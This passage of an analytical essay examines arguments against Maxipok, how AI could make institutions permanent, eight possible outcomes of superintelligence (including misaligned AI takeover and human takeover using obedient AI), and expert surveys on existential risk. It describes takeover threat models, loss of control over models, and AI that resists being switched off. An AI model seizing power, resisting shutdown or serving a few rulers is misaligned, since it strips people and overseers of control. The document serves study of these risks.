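This works only if the limit falls within a narrow range. If we replace the 25 with 0.1, eight billion very happy people would already achieve 99% of the maximum, leaving little to gain from a long future. If we replace it with a trillion, even a large civilisation would be far below the maximum.

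A limit on value may also make little practical difference if other civilisations exist. If there are already a million billion happy aliens, a future with a trillion happy people adds almost exactly ten times as much value as one with 100 billion, so our possible futures again differ greatly in value. Forethought concludes that someone who believes in a limit should often act much as if there were none. The tenfold difference doesn't hold for every formula, though. With tanh(*W*/100), the curve Forethought uses as its illustration, the trillion would add only about 16% more than the 100 billion, even with that many aliens.

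The worst problem for this defence is that the badness of suffering doesn't seem to have a limit. A solar system whose every resource supports beings in agony seems about ten times less bad than a hell ten times larger, even if a paradise ten times larger isn't ten times as good. Bad futures could then vary enormously in value, and wouldn't cluster near zero as Dichotomy requires. About 10^22 star systems are within reach. If happiness in one of them nearly reaches the upper limit, while suffering adds up across them all, even a tiny chance of the worst future could make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Someone who accepted this might favour extinction, contrary to Maxipok.

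One reader thought such futures very unlikely, because beings whose lives weren't worth living could choose to die. The reader made an exception for people who create suffering to threaten altruists. But the argument covers only beings who know how to end their lives and are free to do so, which leaves out animals and any digital minds whose owners won't let them die.

### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

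MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" for whatever produces the most value from a given amount of resources. If only pleasure matters, valorium might be a computer that generates as much pleasure as possible per joule. According to the third defence, valorium is perhaps a thousand times better than nearly everything else people are likely to make, so a future without it is close to worthless by comparison.

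Whether the future will be either very good or nearly worthless depends on how the best uses of matter compare with the ones that future people are likely to choose. The fact that most ways of arranging matter have no value doesn't settle this, because people can aim for the valuable ones. General Motors makes cars because it is trying to, even though most ways of arranging metal don't make a car.

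Some people report experiences far better than the rest of their lives. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

Research on perception suggests the opposite. Each doubling of the strength of a light or sound adds roughly the same amount to how bright or loud it seems, and pleasure may work similarly. But this pattern could hold only among experiences of the same kind. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while both are vastly better than eating ice cream.

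Would you give up ten years as good as the best moments of your life for a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible, and ten neutral years otherwise? If the best possible experience were more than a thousand times better, you should accept. Most people probably wouldn't, but we may be bad at imagining an experience that good. Evolution favored making terrible pain easy to produce, since an animal can lose all chance of reproducing in a minute, but there was little selection pressure for equally intense joy. Other kinds of mind might feel joys that we can't.

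Forethought is agnostic about this defence, which is reasonable given how little evidence there is. One reader of the summary thought the best uses were very likely far better than the others. More importantly, MacAskill and Assadi argue that Dichotomy would fail even if that reader were right.

### What if different groups divide up space?

Suppose valorium is worth a thousand times as much as anything else, and people who want to make it control 30% of the stars. The future is then worth about 30% of the best possible, or about 60% if they control 60%. Individuals might also divide their own wealth between valorium and other things. The future could therefore have any value from zero to the maximum, and a small change in who owns what when settlement begins would change that value.

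A reader objected that dividing space among enough groups would make futures more alike. If each group has an independent 10% chance of choosing valorium, then with ten equal groups there is a 35% chance that none does, and a fair chance that two or three do. With 10,000 groups, the share that choose it is almost certain to be between 9% and 11%. Nearly every future in which we survive long enough to settle space would then have about the same value, so the main task would be surviving until then.

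This objection takes the 10% as fixed. If people could spread better values before settlement and raise that chance to 11%, almost all of these futures would be about a tenth more valuable. Dichotomy rules out this kind of improvement. The reader's argument would still hold if nobody could influence what thousands of distant societies come to value, so the disagreement is partly about how much influence we have.

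Divided resources also matter less if value has a low upper limit. A group with a small share of the stars could then bring the value of the whole future close to that limit, provided nobody else used their share to cause suffering. MacAskill and Assadi accept this point but think that some groups might use their share that way.

### Averaging over uncertainty

Their other general argument is that we don't know which of these views is right. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that every likely future is worth either almost nothing or almost 100, and a 50% chance that all values from 0 to 100 are equally likely. That gives a 40% chance overall that the future is worth between 10 and 90, which is far too high for Dichotomy to be true.

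This calculation assumes that 100 means the same thing on both views. If valorium exists, the best future might be worth 100,000 on the same scale, and everything between 0 and 100 would be close to zero by comparison. Dichotomy would be roughly true again, even for someone unsure whether valorium exists.

Philosophers have no agreed way to compare value between moral theories. If we assume that the best possible future has the same value on every theory, valorium has no special weight. If we assume instead that stubbing a toe is equally bad on every theory, the theory with valorium dominates. Forethought warns that the second method leads to absurd results. Someone who takes seriously a theory on which the best is 1,000 times better than the rest should also consider theories on which it is 100,000 or ten billion times better. If our confidence in these theories falls more slowly than the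 stakes rise, the most far-fetched theory always determines what we should do.

That is a good reason to distrust the second method, but the original averaging also needs a common scale. The argument from uncertainty is therefore weaker than the argument from divided resources, which holds even if we know that valorium exists.

### How an early choice could become permanent

Someone could give up Dichotomy and still defend Maxipok. They might argue that only catastrophes have lasting effects, since empires fall, religions change, and no one can predict how today's laws will affect people a million years from now.

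MacAskill answers this in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He first argues that extinction is less distinctive than it looks, because another civilisation could replace ours. If humans died out but most mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of space at around 50%. A misaligned AI that killed us would probably build a civilisation too. So a sceptic who thinks we can't predict which civilisations are better has no long-run reason to prevent an AI takeover, though most defenders of Maxipok consider preventing one a priority.

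He then explains how AI could make institutions last. A world government could write a constitution, align an AI with the goal of enforcing it, and give that AI control of the police and army. It would store copies of the AI in many places, so that no accident could destroy them all. As later versions learned and changed, it could run the original AI again to check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American Constitution means.

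Several causes of change in the past might also disappear. Stalin died in 1953, but a digital copy of him could have lived on and filled the Politburo and the army with more copies. The makers of digital minds might be able to choose those minds' values precisely, which parents have never been able to do with their children. A dictator could then rule a population designed to love him, without needing secret police. People might even alter their own minds so that no evidence could weaken their religious beliefs or their loyalty to a party. New inventions have often threatened those in power, but this source of change may end if there is eventually little left to invent.

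Space settlement could have a similar effect without a world government. A star system may be much easier to defend than to attack, because an attacker has to cross light-years of space and hit targets it can hardly see. Defenders could surround themselves with dust, or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wants. If so, whoever arrives first could keep a system for as long as they liked, and later trade would still depend on who owned what at the start. Settlement could begin soon after superintelligence, since sending small probes to every star in the galaxy might take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total output. If enforcers travelled with the probes, the rules they enforced would last as well.

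Rulers might not need any of this technology when they first take power. A government that can hold on for ten years might use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the chance of losing power were 10% in the first period and halved in each later one, the government would have about an 81% chance of lasting forever. Even if the chance stayed at 10% per period, the government would have about a 4% chance of surviving 30 periods, which add up to more than ten billion years.

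MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the uncertainty about how valuable the future will be, and most of that third to come from events other than extinction or AI takeover. He and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Both claims are judgements, not results from a model that others could check.

### Could anything last that long?

Even people who take lock-in seriously have doubts about the evidence for it. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, a writer who had argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years called the original discussion of this "pretty hand-wavy". A reader of Forethought's *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go* better, another version of MacAskill's argument, thought MacAskill had some of the causes backwards and expected self-modification and newly designed minds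 to make societies less stable. That seems right for a society where everyone experiments freely, but a ruler could forbid the experiments.

Another critic doubted that an AI's values would stay fixed while it kept learning. An AI told to protect "persons" might meet minds unlike any its makers had imagined, and its idea of a person might slowly shift. Consulting the original version of the AI would catch some of these changes, but that version would also have to judge the new minds using concepts that nobody designed for them. The effects of a constitution might therefore change completely even if its wording stayed the same.

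Keeping control of a star system doesn't depend on such an AI. If star systems really are easy to defend, their owners can keep them permanently, though the owners' values may still change. This makes space settlement the more convincing way for an early choice to have permanent effects.

A longer critique, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, accepts that early choices may have very lasting effects but says MacAskill gives no evidence that we can predict whether those effects are good. For example, immortality would shape the future, but immortal rulers might become wiser by learning from their mistakes. A space treaty signed now might prevent a better one that superintelligent advisers could have helped to write. The difficulty of prediction is a serious problem for anyone who wants to choose permanent rules today. It matters less for some of MacAskill and Assadi's proposals,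 such as a temporary ban on settling space and treaties that expire unless countries renew them, because these leave the decision to people who will know more.

### Is Maxipok still a useful rule of thumb?

Bostrom described Maxipok as at best a rule of thumb, and one commenter on *Against Maxipok* complained that it makes no sense to call a rule of thumb false. A rule of thumb will sometimes give the wrong answer, so the question is whether another rule would do better. An example in which a world government is a mistake can't settle that. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that people work on any "grand challenge" that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. The commenter thought they hadn't shown that people who tried to follow this advice would do more good than people who followed Maxipok.

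The same commenter offered a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which perhaps most of the things that could lock in and predictably make the future worse would leave us with less than 10% of what we could have had. Permanent 5% losses, like the one in the example, would then be rare. There would be exceptions, such as an even split of the stars between a good civilisation and a bad one, but the rule could still guide most decisions.

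If this weaker claim is true, the two sides would often give the same advice. A bad permanent constitution would itself be an existential catastrophe, so people who follow Maxipok would try just as hard to prevent it. The two sides would still disagree about improving futures that are already good.

Maxipok is also easier for rivals to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values should last. That is a reason to prefer the parts of Forethought's advice that postpone decisions. For example, rivals who can't agree on the final rules for space might still agree that nobody should claim it yet.

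### Better Futures

In *Better Futures*, an essay series written partly with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) estimates how much we could gain by improving the futures in which we survive. His example uses numbers close to his own views: an 80% chance that we survive the century, and a future worth 10% of the best feasible one if we do. Making survival certain would add 2% of the best feasible value (20% × 10%). Making every future in which we survive as good as possible would add 72% (80% × 90%), which is 36 times as much. With a 99% chance of survival and a future worth 1%, the ratio would be 9,801.

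Those ratios measure the size of each problem but not how hard it is to solve. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his view, and claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar importance. In the 80% case, work on better futures would do more good than the same effort spent on survival even if it closed only a thirtieth as large a share of its own gap, but nobody knows whether it would close that much.

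He expects a low figure for futures in which we survive, partly because a future can go wrong in many ways. If its value is the product of ten separate factors, such as how people treat digital minds and how they share resources, and each factor is at 80% of its best, the future achieves only about 11% of the best possible value. A great future could still come about if people aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because people set out to build them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think we are very unlikely to get close to the best future unless people try hard to reach it (*Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, 2025).

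The longer critique objects that a product of positive numbers can never be negative, even though people could easily create terrible futures, for example by spreading wild animals' suffering to other planets. In that case, anything that made humanity more powerful might do harm. Moorhouse replied in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that he and MacAskill had left such futures out to keep the argument focused, and that they don't consider them negligible. The omission could change the results a lot. MacAskill tentatively estimates that suffering should count about four to ten times as much as happiness. At the top of that range, a future with a tenth as much suffering as happiness would have no value overall.

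Moorhouse and MacAskill picture the best future as a small island that a ship is trying to reach. One participant in the thread would rather improve the ship, and argued that if we will probably miss the island anyway, we should look for good waters that we can reach and stay in. MacAskill's proposal is closer to this than the island image suggests. He would leave the final destination open for now and aim for what he calls "viatopia", a state in which the risk of catastrophe is low, many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions carefully.

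Moorhouse also warned against reading too much into the percentages. A future that achieves a hundred-thousandth of what is feasible would count as nearly worthless in an argument about Dichotomy, but our own world, even without any of its suffering, might achieve a smaller fraction than that. The people in such a future could have more joy, freedom and discovery than anyone in history, and all of it would be just as real even though something better had been possible.

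## How the outcomes compare and what odds experts give them

The eight futures can be compared by whose aims the AI would serve, how many powers would remain, and what would happen to people. How good each future would be is harder to judge.

| Outcome | Whose aims the AI serves | Powers left | Do people survive? | Do they keep influence? | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First superintelligence takes charge | Depends on the goals it ends up with | One | Depends on its goals | Only if its goals allow it | Only if its goals allow it |
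| Misaligned AI takes over | Its own | One AI or several | Perhaps some or most | No | Almost certainly not |
| Many superintelligences compete* | Their owners', or their own | Many | Probably, if they have property or support | Less and less | Yes, while rivals can still agree on limits |
| People lose influence gradually* | Those of companies and governments that need people less and less | Many | At first | No | Early on |
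| A few people control obedient AI* | Those few people's | One or a few | Probably | Only the rulers | While the rulers disagree or still need others |
| Lasting balance* | Those of many people and AIs | Many | Yes, while it holds | Yes, shared with AIs | Yes |
| Limited enforcer | A short list of agreed rules | One above many | Yes | Yes, within the rules | Only as its rules allow |
| Superintelligence halted, or slow to change society* | Its users' | Many, all human | Yes | Yes, as unequally as today | Yes |

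*Could be a stage on the way to another outcome.

Only the second row requires misaligned AI. In the next three, most people can lose their influence even if every AI does what its owner wants, so solving intent alignment rules out fewer of these outcomes than it seems to. People reliably keep their influence only in the last three rows, though some might survive in every row. MIRI, however, expects nobody to survive a misaligned takeover.

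A lasting balance and a gradual loss of influence could look alike for decades, because both have growing economies, regular elections and many rival AIs. They differ in whether votes and property still change what happens, which is hard for an ordinary citizen to check.

The better outcomes also tend to be easier to leave. Governments can lift a moratorium and a balance can collapse, but voters can't remove a superintelligence that has taken over. Kulveit and colleagues think even a gradual loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible". People would have to keep renewing a good temporary arrangement, because a bad permanent one would only have to begin once. A limited enforcer is meant to make a good arrangement permanent, but it could make its mistakes permanent too. Borretti doubts that even good values would last, because stars will go on forming for at least 100 trillion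 years and a singleton's values might drift as it rewrites itself over that time.

### Which outcomes could lead to others?

A single history could pass through five of the rows. Suppose a moratorium ends and several companies build superintelligence within months of each other. Competition drives wages down, and voters gradually lose influence over governments that no longer need their taxes. Then a president who no longer needs the voters uses seemingly obedient AI to take complete control, but the AI is misaligned and takes over from the president. A better history could also start with a moratorium, if governments used the time to agree on an enforcer or secure a balance.

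Bostrom's case, in the first row, overlaps with three others in a different way. It becomes a misaligned takeover if the first superintelligence has the wrong goals, a human takeover if the superintelligence obeys its makers, and a limited enforcer if they gave it a short list of rules.

This means the probabilities of the eight outcomes needn't add up to 100%. Someone could, without contradiction, give a moratorium a 60% chance and a later AI takeover a 50% chance. To get odds that add up, we would have to ask where the world will be on a particular date, such as the end of 2100, and separate the cases that overlap.

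### Three earlier classifications

The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve scenarios in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, argues that we should start by asking what future we want, not what will happen. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises the twelve:

- **An AI rules:** it could be a Benevolent Dictator that most people welcome, a Protector God that hides so well that many doubt it exists, a Zookeeper that keeps some unhappy humans, or Conquerors that get rid of us.
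- **An AI only guards its position:** the Gatekeeper prevents anyone from building a second superintelligence and otherwise interferes as little as it can.
- **Humans rule the AI:** people confine an Enslaved God and use what it invents.
- **AIs replace us gently:** humans come to see their Descendants as worthy heirs.
- **Humans and machines live together:** one utopia relies on property rights, and the other abolishes property and guarantees everyone an income.
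- **Nobody builds superintelligence:** a surveillance state bans the research, people return to a life like that of the Amish, or humanity destroys itself first.

Tegmark's question is a good way to find out what people value, but it leaves out how we would get to each future. None of his twelve scenarios is a gradual loss of human influence, perhaps because nobody would choose one, and none has AI becoming very capable but changing society slowly. The Enslaved God could serve a democracy or a tyrant, which would be very different futures for everyone else. SuperSummary, a publisher of study guides, sorts the twelve into peaceful coexistence, human extinction and the prevention of superintelligence. The Zookeeper doesn't fit any of these groups well, because its humans survive but hate their lives.

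*Five Worlds of AI* (2023), by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, describes five possible futures. In AI-Fizzle, progress soon stalls. If AI doesn't fizzle and civilisation continues in a recognisable form, the result is either Futurama, where AI is a mostly beneficial tool, or AI-Dystopia, where it enriches a tiny elite and makes surveillance much worse. If civilisation is no longer recognisable, the AIs either look after us like kind gods (Singularia) or wipe us out (Paperclipalypse).

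After its first question, this scheme sorts futures mainly by how good they are, so it reveals little about who is in charge. People in Singularia have everything except influence and may have been displaced as thoroughly as in a gradual loss of influence, but the scheme still counts their world as a utopia. Aaronson and Barak say in *Five Worlds of AI* that they chose extreme cases, that the world could move from one to another, and that some people might see a Futurama where others see an AI-Dystopia. One reader wanted them to include a world like Hanson's, where everything changes quickly and people disagree about whether the change is good. Another noticed that one camp of researchers argues about Futurama and AI-Dystopia while another argues about Singularia and Paperclipalypse, which helps explain why the two camps seldom agree.

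Borretti's tree from November 2026 has ten outcomes and comes closest to the comparison above. Most of them depend on whether we reach superintelligence. If we don't, but lesser AI still automates almost all jobs, the result is a "permanent underclass" whose position depends on how much capital they owned when automation arrived. If we do, the outcome depends on whether we solve alignment and, if so, which kind. Two outcomes branch off before the question of superintelligence: an international ban, and a catastrophe in which AI helps someone end the world. A terrorist could cause the catastrophe, but so could an official laboratory that accidentally started a pandemic while using AI to speed up its work on dangerous viruses.

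The order of Borretti's questions leaves some outcomes off his tree. He asks how many superintelligences there are only if they are intent-aligned, so value alignment always leads to a singleton, and no branch has many misaligned AIs competing with one another. The tree also has no place for Bostrom's world of rich superintelligent firms and worthless human labour, because Borretti asks about full automation only where superintelligence never arrives.

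### What the February 2026 survey can't tell us

In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people answered 70% or more.

That question divides the future in two. A 25% answer combines extinction with several futures in which people survive, and the other 75% combines a lasting balance, a moratorium and anything else the respondent doesn't count as disempowerment. Suppose three people hold the following views:

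| | Extinction | People survive under AI rule | A few people rule everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 24% | 1% | 0% | 25% |
| Ben | 3% | 20% | 2% | 25% |
| Cara | 3% | 2% | 20% | 25% |

All three could answer 25%, but they have different worries. Ann might want a ban on superintelligence, while Cara might care most about who commands it. Cara could also answer 5%, because humans are still in charge under a human dictator. The question is unclear about whether that counts as human disempowerment.

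The respondents' comments show that they read the question differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. Another excluded any future in which human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence, even if present-day humans had disappeared. A third excluded a deliberate handover to successors that kept many of our values. A fourth wondered how much control most of us have over our lives even today.

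We need another estimate to separate extinction from survival. Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at one in four. If the whole 25% were misaligned takeover, that would imply about a 6% chance of extinction and a 19% chance that people survive but lose power.

The attendees did distinguish between the cases when they discussed priorities. Of the 59, 43 wanted the field to put more resources into preventing human takeover. On average, the group leaned slightly towards putting less into work on misaligned AI, though those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more. One critic pointed out that the question was ambiguous, because some people may have voted for more of everything while others imagined dividing a fixed budget.

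The same critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared ideas, recommended essays by prominent members of the group that called for more work on human takeover, and then reported the resulting agreement as the view of the field's leaders. He guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. The organisers accepted that the attendees were a selected group, but thought many had answered before reading the essays. Another critic named five schools of thought outside the main group, including those of MIRI and of campaigners for a pause. An attendee thought about half of the five were decently represented.

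The criticism is persuasive because people who think the risk is tiny rarely go to a summit about it. The 25% figure is good evidence of what one worried community believes, but not of what experts in general believe.

### What AI researchers said in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger survey that reached beyond that community, to 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In one question, respondents divided 100% among five grades of long-run outcome from human-level AI: extremely good, on balance good, roughly neutral, on balance bad and extremely bad. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least 5% to an extremely good outcome.

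The five grades include a merely decent future, which the summit question did not. They still don't show who is in charge, since a kind dictator and a healthy democracy might get the same grade.

Random subsets of the same researchers were also asked about the combined chance of extinction or disempowerment. According to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, between 41% and 51% of them put it above 10%, depending on the wording. Only 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. Some of the gap could come from researchers who expect disempowerment but don't consider it extremely bad. The questions also had different conditions. Scher and colleagues point out that the 38% figure assumes someone builds AI that can outperform humans at every task.

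On the most general of the joined questions, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. IFLScience calls the 5% a mean, but a few high answers can raise the mean well above the median. If nine people answer 5% and one answers 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. Neither figure shows that one person disagrees sharply with the other nine.

The wording of questions about dates had even larger effects. Researchers expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but not every occupation until 2116, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. The forecast for tasks was 17 years away when Grace and colleagues asked for the year in which the milestone would become 50% likely, but 34 years away when they inferred it from answers about how likely it was by certain years.

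Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking people for the probability of extinction promotes the idea. That may be true, but respondents could answer 0%, and some did. It would be a more serious problem if only people who care about the topic had replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the survey, checked for this and found that most groups responded at similar rates.

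*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a self-selected audience at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to nearly the same question, three times the researchers' figure. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges to choose from, and AI had improved a great deal since 2023.

The researchers' forecasts of progress were far too slow in at least one case. They expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one less than three years later, in September 2026. Even in 2025, a quarter of the experts in a survey described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gave AI only a 30% chance of solving one by 2040. This doesn't show that the researchers also underestimated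 the danger, but anyone who gave low odds of catastrophe because superintelligence seemed decades away now has less reason to.

### Newer surveys and forecasts

AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions another round of the researcher survey in 2024, with results still to come. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a different survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This finding doesn't show which outcome they fear.

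People outside AI research are worried too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of American national security professionals, including retired generals and admirals. Sixty-one percent estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe to be at or above the level at which they would stop pushing for American leadership in AI. They answered before the recent incidents in which AI companies lost control of their models.

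*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk over the next five years, both on the present course and with practical safeguards. With safeguards, they still put the chance of a catastrophe above 10% for five of the risks, including power centralisation. But "catastrophic" included losses of more than $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause.

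*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives the most specific estimate for human takeover, a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. If there is a 50% chance that both happen, the overall figure is about 12%. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes led only by the head of an AI company are less likely, adding up to about 8%, because a government can see such a company becoming too powerful and stop it. The figures combine gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings, so they are most useful for comparing routes.

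Individual forecasts became front-page news in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collects several, including one from Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on alignment. He and Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, were describing different outcomes:

| Who | What the odds are of | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5% |
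| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | Median 25% |
| Security professionals, 2026 | AI beyond human control, with no way to regain it | Within 10 years | 33% of them expected it |
| Security professionals, 2026 | At least 10 million deaths | 2050 | 40% of them gave it at least 5% |
| nonplus, 2026 | Fewer than 25 people controlling the future | No date | 23%, if superintelligence arrives this century and is aligned |
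| Hubinger, 2026 | Human extinction | Within 10 years | Over 10% |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things going "really, really badly" | No date | 25% |

Averaging these numbers, or using them to rank people by pessimism, would be a mistake because they cover different outcomes and periods. Hubinger's 10% covers only extinction within ten years, which makes it in one respect more alarming than Amodei's 25%.

Forecasters answering the question *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) on the prediction site Metaculus gave Futurama about 30%, AI-Dystopia 26% and Singularia 18%, which left about a quarter for everything else. They therefore thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would transform society while civilisation stayed recognisable, as in Futurama and AI-Dystopia. However, they had little reason to bet on Paperclipalypse, because they would not survive to earn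 points for a correct forecast.

### Asking the machines

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the joined question from 2023. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. Answers rose with the price of the model, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive.

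Kauk also asked for the most likely cause, which helps separate some of the cases. Loss of control over AI made up 88% of the models' answers, and competitive pressure made up 10%. Malicious use, the option closest to a human takeover, almost never appeared, although it was the danger that the summit attendees most wanted to devote more resources to.

The models' agreement is weak evidence about the future, because they were trained on the same human writing. Nearly a fifth of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models may partly be repeating the surveys described above. Kauk warns that the models could give people the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist.

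### Why the odds differ so much

In *We're all going to die?*, the political scientist Gunitsky (2026) argues that these percentages create an illusion of precision. We can calculate the odds of a lottery, but we have no past cases of superintelligence to count. He accepts that people can still use numbers to express how confident they are. That seems right. If we know what it refers to, a rough number is more informative than "a real risk", which could mean 1% or 50%.

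Experts disagree widely about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun puts it near zero. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two groups. One sees AI as a tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, and the other sees it as an agent that may resist. The first group knew less about the arguments for AI risk. Only about 10% of the people he contacted replied, so the survey is better evidence of which beliefs go together than of how common they are.

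Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments in hundreds of podcast interviews. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about what AI will be able to do and about cause and effect. LeCun and Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology, but they disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. New evidence could therefore, in principle, bring them closer.

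That finding may not extend to all eight outcomes. Almost everyone thinks extinction would be terrible, so there is little disagreement about values in that case. People disagree much more about whether it would be bad to live comfortably under a kind AI, or to hand the world to happy successors. In the same interviews, Koçak and colleagues found that values and definitions mattered more when people discussed whether AI companions can replace human ones.

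Better questions would separate these disagreements. *Ranking the endgames of AI development* uses separate tests for whether over 99.9% of people die within a century of a takeover, whether ten or fewer companies control superintelligence, and whether most people would rather be alive than dead. A forecaster could give odds for each, and people could use the same forecast whether they dread disempowerment or think it would be harmless.
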